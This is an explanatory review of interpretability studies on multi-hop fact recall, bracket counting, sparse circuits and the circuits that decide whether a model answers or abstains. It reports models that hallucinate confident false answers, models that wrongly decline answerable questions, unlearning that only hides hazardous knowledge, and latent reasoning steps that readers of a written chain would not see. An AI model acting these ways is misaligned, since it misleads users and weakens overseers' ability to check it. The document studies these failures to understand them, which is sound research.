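All of this concerns questions that models get right. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, compared right and wrong answers in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To reduce shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could answer with part of it missing, for instance if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". Among the questions a model got wrong, they kept only those where it answered both halves correctly when asked separately.

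They looked for the bridge entity with a method called Patchscopes, which uses the model to describe its own activations. They saved a vector from the original run, for example the one at "Imagine". They ran a second prompt, which gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ended with the placeholder "x". During this run, they replaced the vector at "x" with the saved one. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the vector at "Imagine" contained enough information to identify him.

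In the questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity (Lennon) first became readable at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") around layer 8 of 40, on average. The final answer became readable at the last token ("is") around layer 17. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention between these two positions, seven layers at a time, and found that the relevant information moved mostly in the middle layers. So the model appears to identify Lennon first, pass that result to the last token, and then look up his spouse.

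They use this order to explain the failures. A transformer runs each layer once per token, and different layers hold different facts. If the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that could supply his spouse, it can't go back to them, so it fails even though it knows both facts.

The measured delays only partly support this. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but in Llama 2 7B the gap was just 0.2 layers. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier in failures. These averages also exclude every question where Patchscopes never found the bridge entity, which for most of the models meant from a third to half or more of the questions.

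Biran and colleagues also report that in five of the six models, information tended to leave the first position earlier in failures, perhaps before the model had finished processing it. But their test was looser for wrong answers than for correct ones, so it could detect an effect earlier in failures. Blocking attention had to make a correct answer wrong to count as an effect, while any change in the text counted for a wrong answer.

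### Giving the model a second pass

Back-patching tests the timing account more directly. Biran and colleagues saved the vector at one position after a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The run then continued as usual, so the vector passed through the layers in between a second time, without any training or new information.

They tried this separately at the end of the first hop and at the last token, with different pairs of layers. They counted a failure as fixed if at least one pair led to the right answer.

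| Model | Average layer where the bridge entity appears, right answers | Same, wrong answers | Failures fixed at the end of the first hop | Failures fixed at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

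In 32% to 66% of failures, the model had the information it needed, and rerunning some of its layers was enough to produce the correct answer. At the last token, the most successful patches moved vectors from late layers to early ones, as one would expect if the model had run out of layers for the second step.

The figures are generous, though, because each pair of layers gives the model another attempt. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and one with 80 has 3,160. Someone who didn't know the answer wouldn't know which pair to use. It would help to know how often an unrelated vector, inserted in the same place, also produces the right answer. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to run a model.

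Back-patching also can't separate two versions of the timing account, because it gives the model more layers in which to finish and also gives the intermediate result access to facts that only the earlier layers may hold. Either change could improve an answer. If a late bridge entity were the main problem, one might expect the largest gains in the models with the longest delays. Llama 3 8B has the longest delay, but back-patching fixed a larger share of failures in both Pythia models, one of which shows no delay. Six models are too few to rule the idea out, but the results suggest that delay is only part of the problem.

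Asking the model to write out its steps is a much better remedy, as Biran and colleagues acknowledge. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model processes the name from the first layer, so all its layers are available for recalling the second fact. A user who only wants the right answer therefore has little need for this circuit.

### Facts learned apart

Later work focuses less on when the model finds the bridge entity and more on whether the upper layers ever learned to use the second fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The model saw every fact on its own, as well as 273,600 two-hop questions built from only 95% of the facts. The remaining 2,000 facts can be called isolated, because the model never had to combine them with any others.

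| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Model with looped layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Perfect on new questions | 100% |
| Isolated | Seen in combinations | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Seen in combinations | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could start from an isolated fact but couldn't finish with one, even though it had learned all of them.

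The reason seems to lie in what the upper layers do during training. The model had identified the bridge entity by layer 5. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector for that entity with the same entity's vector from a different fact. Early in training, this usually broke the answer. It stopped doing so at about the time the model began to answer new questions correctly, so the first step had become reliable.

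When the model recalls a single fact, by contrast, the lower layers have found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map from the layer 5 vector to the final one was nearly perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. The upper layers had never been trained to perform that step on isolated facts.

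This supports Biran and colleagues' idea that later layers can lack the second fact, even if the bridge entity does not appear unusually late. Zhang and colleagues call their explanation complete, which is reasonable for a model of this size trained on artificial facts. For a large model, nobody knows which facts the training text combined, and most well-known facts were probably combined somewhere in it.

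The looped model in the table runs the same four layers twice, so its second pass can use facts stored for the first. In effect, this builds back-patching into the model and trains the model to use it. In the standard model, the layer 5 vector for a bridge entity had almost no similarity to the layer 1 vector for the same entity given as an ordinary input (a cosine of −0.003). With looping, the similarity rose to 0.81. On natural-language questions made from Wikidata, a looped model of the same type scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

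Looping may not be enough in harder cases. Zhang and colleagues chose which facts to isolate at random, and each entity had 20 facts, so nearly every bridge entity had appeared in some other combination during training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested questions whose bridge entities appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer and two looped designs answered almost none of them.

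Zhang and Chen then built looped models called Baton, which turn the intermediate result back into the entity's token embedding before the second pass. This is close to writing down the entity's name without showing it. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answer.

However, language models normally learn to predict every token, and when Baton was trained this way, its accuracy rose and then fell. The model still recalled both facts during the decline, but the second hop stopped working. When the researchers split the training gradient into three terms and removed the two that depended on the particular training set, accuracy peaked higher but still declined. So a model may learn to combine facts and later lose the ability, which a test at the end of training would miss.

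*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difficulty at a larger scale. Its two-hop questions asked directly for a birth year that the model could reach only through an intermediate person. Most models scored near chance. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. None of the tested combinations of attention and recurrent layers made two-hop reasoning reliable.

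These results make it risky to assume that a model that can answer the Dallas question can combine any two facts it knows. They are still consistent with the Dallas example, because Claude's training data probably mentioned Dallas, Texas and Austin together many times, and a commercial model may have had far more training in total.

*Physics of Language Models* also gives a reason to care about latent steps even when models write out their reasoning. If a model silently combined two facts in each step it wrote down, ten written steps could cover twenty hops instead of ten. Someone reading those steps would see only half of the hops, so the circuit may matter more for oversight than for getting the right answer.

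### Tracing recall through neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the model's own MLP neurons instead of a replacement model's features. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap looked at the texts that activate each neuron, as researchers usually do, and also at what the neuron adds, using the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which reads from middle layers the words a model is disposed to say.

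One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both when the prompt asks for the author of the fourth Gospel and when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of the texts that activate it didn't mention John. Judged by those texts, the neuron looks like a mixture of religion and computer security, but it promotes the same name in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This might help explain why back-patching works in large models, since an early layer must be able to use a vector from a later one. The near-zero similarity in Zhang and colleagues' standard model is evidence against meaning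 being shared across layers, but that model was tiny and its facts were artificial.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so recall seems to use several interpretable paths at once. This updates the view from 2022 and 2023 that recall ran through a few important places. It also fits with how hard it is to edit facts in a model, because a fact that many neurons support can't be deleted from a single place.

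"Related to the fact" is a fairly loose standard. Neurons for Texas, for cities and for country music could all count as related to Austin, though only some of them would help the model answer Austin rather than Houston.

In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who checked only the model's answers could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone, so in this case looking inside the model would change a decision about whether to release it.

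Goodfire published similar evidence about neurons the same month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

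In the blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) checked the sparsity result on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire had left out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons in Goodfire's own model, up from 7.8%.

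These counts cover everything a model does to predict a token, including grammar and formatting, so a single fact should involve far fewer neurons. But someone tracing why a large model failed to get from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono would still have to find the relevant ones among hundreds of thousands.

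## Closing brackets

To finish the line of Python "print(str(str(454", a model only has to count the open brackets and close all three. Yet models that can write short working programs sometimes get the count wrong. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. One of them, Llama 2 7B, solved 19 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, but closed four brackets correctly only 1% of the time.

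The error does little harm, since Python reports it as soon as someone runs the code. It also seems to be much rarer in newer models. A programmer in the forum thread *#_ as a semantic block-closing marker for LLM-friendly Clojure* wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 almost never had trouble with brackets and could fix its own slips. Newer models can also list open brackets in their reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) when told to follow a bracket-matching procedure. Similar mistakes persist in Markdown, and *LatentMD* (2026) is a benchmark for code blocks that models close too early or not at all. Bracket errors are still worth studying, mainly because the right answer is always known, which gives researchers a good chance of tracing a wrong one to its source.

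### Components that count and components that don't

Each of the seven models has a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so it has to choose among four tokens. Rai and colleagues wrote a set of prompts for each count. Every prompt has a comment, such as "#print the string 454", followed by an unfinished line, and within a set only the number changes. With one or two brackets to close, every model scored at least 99%.

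| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

The researchers then used direct logit attribution to test each attention head and many MLP neurons separately. They marked a component correct on a prompt if it gave the right token at least as high a logit as the other three. A component that always gives two brackets the highest logit is therefore correct on every two-bracket prompt and wrong on all the others. So Rai and colleagues treat a component as part of a sound mechanism only if it is at least 70% accurate on more than one bracket count. They call the less reliable mechanisms faulty.

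In CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy on only one count and six did so on two. Only L30H0 (layer 30, head 0) did so on all four. It was almost 100% accurate, better than the full model's average of 96%. It attends mostly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. The head in the same place in Llama 2 was reliable only for two and three brackets, so the further training may have improved a head that already worked for some counts.

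In an earlier study of CodeLlama, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) compared two heads, L30H0 and L27H24, that attend to much the same places. L30H0 promotes the number of brackets still missing, but L27H24 always promotes two, which helps when two are missing and hurts when three or four are. L27H24's attention pattern looks right, and the fault lies in what the head adds to the residual stream.

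A neuron can also be unreliable because the vector it adds is fixed and only its activation varies. In CodeLlama, the vector of neuron L19N11 raises the logits of both three and four brackets and lowers the logit of one. On one-bracket prompts, the neuron's activation averages −1.04, which reverses the vector, so the neuron promotes the right answer. On four-bracket prompts, the activation averages +1.29, so the neuron promotes three brackets as well as four. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion. They argue that a neuron can be reliable for at most two of the four counts, because its vector can only be added or subtracted.

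Noisy promotion was common. The researchers counted a token as promoted if its logit was at least half of the component's highest logit. A few components promoted the right token on most of the prompts that needed it, but none promoted a token only when it was right. The model's answer therefore depends on fairly small differences, added up over many components.

The invented numbers below show what a failure on a three-bracket prompt might look like. Each number is the amount a component adds to the logit of three brackets minus the amount it adds to the logit of two.

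| Component | Contribution |
|---|---|
| A head that counts correctly | +2.0 |
| A head that always promotes two brackets | −1.1 |
| A neuron that adds 1.5 to three brackets and 1.3 to two | +0.2 |
| Many weak components together | −1.4 |
| Total | −0.3 |

The model writes two brackets, even though its strongest component favours three. The next section describes a similar problem, in which a signal that should stop the model from answering comes too late.

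### Strengthening the reliable heads

In the invented example, multiplying the first head's output by 1.5 would raise its contribution to +3.0 and the total to +0.7, and the model would write three brackets. Rai and colleagues used this idea in a method called RASTEER. They ranked components first by how many counts each handled reliably, then by how consistently and selectively each promoted the right token. They then multiplied the top components' outputs by a fixed number between 1.1 and 2. They strengthened the same components for every count and at every position, because a user wouldn't know in advance how many brackets a line needed.

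In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five attention heads raised accuracy on three brackets from 0% to 100%, and strengthening ten raised accuracy on four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on every bracket count, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Strengthening neurons helped much less, and strengthening 60 of them in GPT-2 XL had no effect on three-bracket prompts.

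The change inside the model may have been smaller than these jumps suggest. The prompts in a set are nearly identical, so a model that scores the wrong token slightly above the right one on one prompt will probably do so on most. A small change in the logits could then raise accuracy from 0% to 100%. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

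They used HumanEval to check for damage to general coding ability. After they strengthened 20 heads, Llama 2 solved 28 problems instead of 19, Pythia solved 18 instead of 17, and CodeLlama solved 49 instead of 50. It is unclear whether better bracket counting produced Llama 2's extra solutions. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

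The method also helped with some arithmetic. Strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%. Llama 3 8B improved by 6 percentage points on multiplication but only 2 on addition, where it was already right 82% of the time. GPT-2 XL still got every addition wrong, perhaps because it had no reliable heads to strengthen.

### Does the repair prove the diagnosis?

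Strengthening a head that already favours the right token is almost bound to help, but RASTEER fixed the three- and four-bracket prompts without spoiling the easier ones, using the same heads and the same multiplier throughout. A head that always promotes four brackets couldn't have done that. So the repaired models must have had information about the right count that they weren't using well.

That doesn't show that the heads were counting brackets, because every nested call in these prompts uses "str" and a head could get the right answer by counting that word. *Patterning* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in small models that learn to judge whether a string of brackets is balanced. On the training data, a model can score perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. Only unfamiliar strings such as ")(" show which rule it learned.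 Miller and colleagues also used more varied prompts, with other functions and with some brackets already closed. On these, CodeLlama's accuracy on three brackets was only 76.2%, and all the failures were on prompts with nine to eleven opening brackets.

There is less evidence that the faulty components cause the errors. In the invented sum, removing the head that always promotes two brackets would also have fixed the answer, by raising the total to +0.8. A more direct test would weaken such heads without changing the reliable ones. Miller and colleagues had suggested weakening L27H24, but RASTEER only strengthens components.

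A repair also doesn't identify a unique cause. Rai and colleagues compared their heads with those identified as important by activation patching. In Pythia, they could raise accuracy to about 100% by strengthening four heads chosen by either method, even though the two sets had no heads in common.

In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on the four-bracket prompts to about 100%. Also strengthening five heads identified by patching as important at earlier positions in the text reduced accuracy to 4%. These five heads probably supply information that later components need in a particular amount, so strengthening a head can hurt performance even when the task depends on it.

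The explanation falls short most clearly for GPT-2 Small. The model had as many heads that were accurate on four brackets as GPT-2 Medium, and its best heads were about as selective, yet strengthening them didn't fix the model. Rai and colleagues conclude that some unexplored factor is responsible. Their method assumes that the components' contributions add together, so it could miss components that suppress noise from others.

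### A bracket counter small enough to trace

Rai and colleagues studied only the last step, in which a component's output affects the logits directly. They could tell that L30H0 promoted the right count, but not how the model had computed it. Tracing the whole computation is easier in a model with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

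The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit severely reduced performance on that task.

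In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" or a nested list with "]]". Gao and colleagues describe the circuit in three steps:

1. The model's initial vector for "[" marks the token as an open bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to every token so far and averages these marks. Its output is therefore roughly the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens.
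3. A head in layer 4 acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, the head promotes "]]".

Because the circuit averages over tokens instead of counting brackets, the researchers could predict when the model would fail. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among 20 tokens, an average of 0.1, and a flat list of the same length has one, an average of 0.05. If the nested list grows to 80 tokens, its average drops to 0.025, below that of the short flat list. The model should then wrongly write "]" instead of "]]". It made this mistake on long lists, even with the rest of the network restored, and the errors closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. The circuit also implies that a stray "[" in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the model write "]]", and the model did so.

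These predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its small size. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but showed that the search can also find circuits the model doesn't use. One test searched for a circuit that would continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The equivalent circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

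Drori also searched for circuits that choose "him" or "her" in sentences about a man and a woman. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people were the same gender, although the full model usually chose correctly. Drori mostly set the unused parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, so the criticism may not apply equally to their circuits. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted the full model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which is the kind of test Drori's circuits failed.

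### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

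Even in a small model, the work is slow. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple to examine closely, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit's six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the short description above leaves out 59 other components. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights can be explained on their own in sparse models, but not in dense ones.

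Some evidence suggests that the bracket results also apply to dense models. Long lists fooled dense models of similar ability too, as expected if they also averaged over the text. But long lists could be difficult for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than tracing the same circuit in a dense model. A probe can read bracket depth in real Python from Pythia-160M, nearing its best accuracy about halfway through the layers. However, *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that most of the brackets are only shallowly nested, and the probe was already 86% accurate at the input. The probe also doesn't show how the model uses the depth.

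Gao and colleagues tried a more direct comparison. They trained a sparse model to match a dense one, using "bridges" to translate activations between the two. For a task about closing quotation marks, they changed the sparse model's feature for quote type and transferred the change to a four-layer dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quote where the text needed a double one. A second experiment, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. The same method could test the bracket circuit. If changing the averaged signal in the sparse model made a dense model write the wrong number of brackets, that would be much better evidence that both models use the same mechanism.

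## Answering confidently without knowing

In the bracket task, a model can have the right count in its activations and still write the wrong token, because unreliable components influence the output more than the components that count the brackets. Something similar may happen when a model hallucinates, or makes up a fact and states it with confidence. Its activations often contain signs that it doesn't have the answer.

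A confident wrong answer does more harm than a missing bracket in code. No program reports the error, and people often ask about a medicine or a law because they can't check the answer themselves. Researchers want to know whether the model fails to detect that it lacks the information, or detects this and answers anyway. Declining to answer for lack of information is separate from refusing a harmful request.

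### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the names in between. They used SAEs to find features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

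The best features distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones across all four kinds of name. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "20 Angry Men". In Gemma 2 2B, the features separated the two groups best from about layer 9 of 26, so the model makes this distinction fairly early.

The features also affected whether the chat version of the model answered. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When they changed the weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors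 were about twice as large as the residual stream itself, so the experiments are better evidence of what these features can do than of what they normally do. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Recognizing a name also seems to affect how well the model recalls facts about it. The attention heads that extract facts from a name attend less to unfamiliar names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to familiar ones. The same feature may therefore make the model both more likely to decline to answer and less able to retrieve the fact.

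### Why Claude declines to answer about Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how they interact. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". That is a reasonable text prediction, because the next word is probably a sport. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology that it couldn't find a record of him. During fine-tuning, it had learned to decline.

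The attribution graphs for Batkin and Jordan suggest the following steps:

1. Features that respond to any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features. The model therefore leans towards declining by default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. "Michael Jordan" also activates features for known names and known answers. These suppress both of the other groups, and the model answers "Basketball".
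4. "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate the known-name features. Features related to sport still promote the name of a sport, but the "can't answer" features outvote them.

The intervention results mostly fit this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words such as "Underspecified". However, activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make Claude decline, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

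Invented names are a convenient test because nobody can know anything about them. They may also be a fair substitute for obscure real names, since *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave similarly on nonexistent and rare concepts.

### A name the model half knows

The default can be expected to fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one.

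The known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer features, Claude eventually declined. So Claude probably recognised Karpathy's name and answered as if it also knew his papers. Once it started to answer, a famous paper on deep learning was a plausible guess.

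This is one example, and the researchers again needed strong interventions. But it suggests that mistakes of this kind should be most common for names a model knows a little about. Ferrando and colleagues left out roughly those names, so their clean separation between known and unknown names may make the problem look easier than it is.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that fits the other explanation, in which the model has a warning signal and answers anyway. They compared right and wrong answers from Gemma 2B, an older chat model, excluding the questions it had declined. One feature was more active just before the wrong answers. In ordinary text, it responded to passages about things nobody had disclosed or established, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

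The feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The feature therefore did better than chance, but it still often scored a right answer above a wrong one.

### Measuring the choice to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice itself. They tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks:

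- KUQ asks questions without a passage. The unanswerable ones concern matters that nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 tests reading. Its unanswerable questions sound plausible, but the passage doesn't support an answer.
- MuSiQue requires several facts from the supplied documents, and in the unanswerable version one of the necessary documents is missing.

For each question, the researchers compared two logits just before the model wrote its first token:

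Δ = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

Seventeen tokens counted as abstaining, including "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know". Every other token counted as answering. If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards an answer. The sign of Δ matched the model's full response 97.6% of the time. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then changed course.

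Δ was usually higher for questions that had an answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.811 across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. Even so, 27% of unanswerable questions were on the answering side, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment, a failure of control rather than knowledge.

The models made the opposite mistake about as often, leaning towards declining about 29% of answerable questions on average. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly declined 74% of the answerable MuSiQue questions and wrongly answered only 1.6% of the unanswerable ones. The models were often poor at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and a general bias towards answering can't explain the results.

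### Finding the components

Δ is a logit difference, so direct logit attribution can split it into contributions from attention heads and MLP layers. To find the components that mattered most, Nguyen and colleagues used a procedure called causal gating:

1. They chose 72 to 87 candidate components per model, based on how differently each contributed to Δ on answerable and unanswerable questions.
2. They multiplied each candidate's output by an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, without changing the model's weights.
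3. From that starting point, they trained the gates twice more, once with added pressure to open them all and once with added pressure to close them all.
4. They kept the components whose gates resisted. If a gate stayed open under pressure to close, they called its component commitment-promoting. If a gate stayed closed under pressure to open, they called its component abstention-promoting.

They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight. The resulting circuits contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's heads and MLP layers, with a median of 5.2%. The sum of a circuit's contributions plus a constant had the same sign as the full Δ on 88.4% of test questions. Most disagreements were on questions where Δ was close to zero.

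### An early lead and a late correction

One unanswerable KUQ question illustrates the proposed failure mechanism. The earlier layers of Qwen 3.5 4B increasingly favoured answering it. Components in the late layers pushed towards abstaining, but Δ was still +3.25 at the end. The best answering token was therefore about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one, and the model answered.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same general pattern across the ten models. The running total of contributions rose through about the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually abstained correctly or answered wrongly. The total then fell sharply below zero when the model abstained correctly, but when it answered wrongly, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through and fell too little afterwards. So a model seems to favour answering at first, even when it eventually abstains correctly.

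This doesn't prove that the model detects the problem late. Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects, so it could attribute the whole correction to a late layer even if a middle layer had detected the problem and passed that information on. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature, which works well by layer 9, could affect the output indirectly like this. To test the timing, researchers could patch the middle layers with activations from an answerable question and see whether the late correction disappeared.

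The names of the two groups have a more serious problem. The gating rule depends on how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question, not on the contribution's direction. The second example in the table comes from the paper, and the first applies the same rule to invented numbers.

| What the component does | Contribution to Δ, answerable | Contribution to Δ, unanswerable | Its label |
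|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes towards abstaining only when there is no answer | 0 | −1 | Commitment-promoting |
| Pushes towards answering, most strongly when there is no answer | +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |

The first component helps to separate the two kinds of question, which a reliable model needs to do, so training keeps its gate open. Its label, however, suggests that it causes the problem. The second component makes the model hallucinate, so training closes its gate.

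This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components made the models abstain less, when it should have made them abstain more. The models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions, and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 when the researchers removed the same number of random components. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, which describes them better than "commitment-promoting" does.

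Removing the abstention-promoting components also increased answering on average, with 17.1% of questions changing to answering and 7.8% to abstaining. But Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini account for much of the average increase, and in four of the ten models, more questions changed to abstaining than to answering. There is good evidence that a small set of components affects whether a model answers, but weaker evidence that they form two groups, one that promotes answering and one that corrects it.

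### Turning each group up

The researchers also multiplied the components' outputs instead of removing them. They measured false abstentions on answerable questions and false answers on unanswerable ones.

| | False abstentions | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting components × 3 | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components × 3 | 41.5% | 19.7% |

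At this strength, each group had the effect its name suggests, but neither change made the models much better at choosing. The average of the two error rates was 30.8% before the changes, 31.4% after one and 30.6% after the other. The bracket repair had avoided this trade-off.

As the researchers raised the multiplier from 10 to 1,000, amplifying the commitment-promoting components removed nearly all false abstentions. But amplifying the abstention-promoting components by 100 or 1,000 left many false answers, and in most models the false-answer rate returned almost to its original level. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before the next layer, so an extremely large output outweighs everything else in it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the test therefore shows each component's own effect on later layers, and that the abstention signal is too weak to guarantee abstention.

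Damage to the model could produce the same asymmetry. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining and the tens of thousands of others count as answering, so a model that writes nonsense will nearly always seem to have answered. Amplifying random components by the same amounts would show how much of the effect comes from damage.

### A better rule for abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide when a model should abstain. Its inputs were the separate contributions of the circuit's components and a few summary statistics. Following the sign of Δ gave 69.2% accuracy, and the network raised this by 12.2 points to 81.4%. A logistic regression on the same inputs gained 10.6 points, so a linear model could extract most of the useful information.

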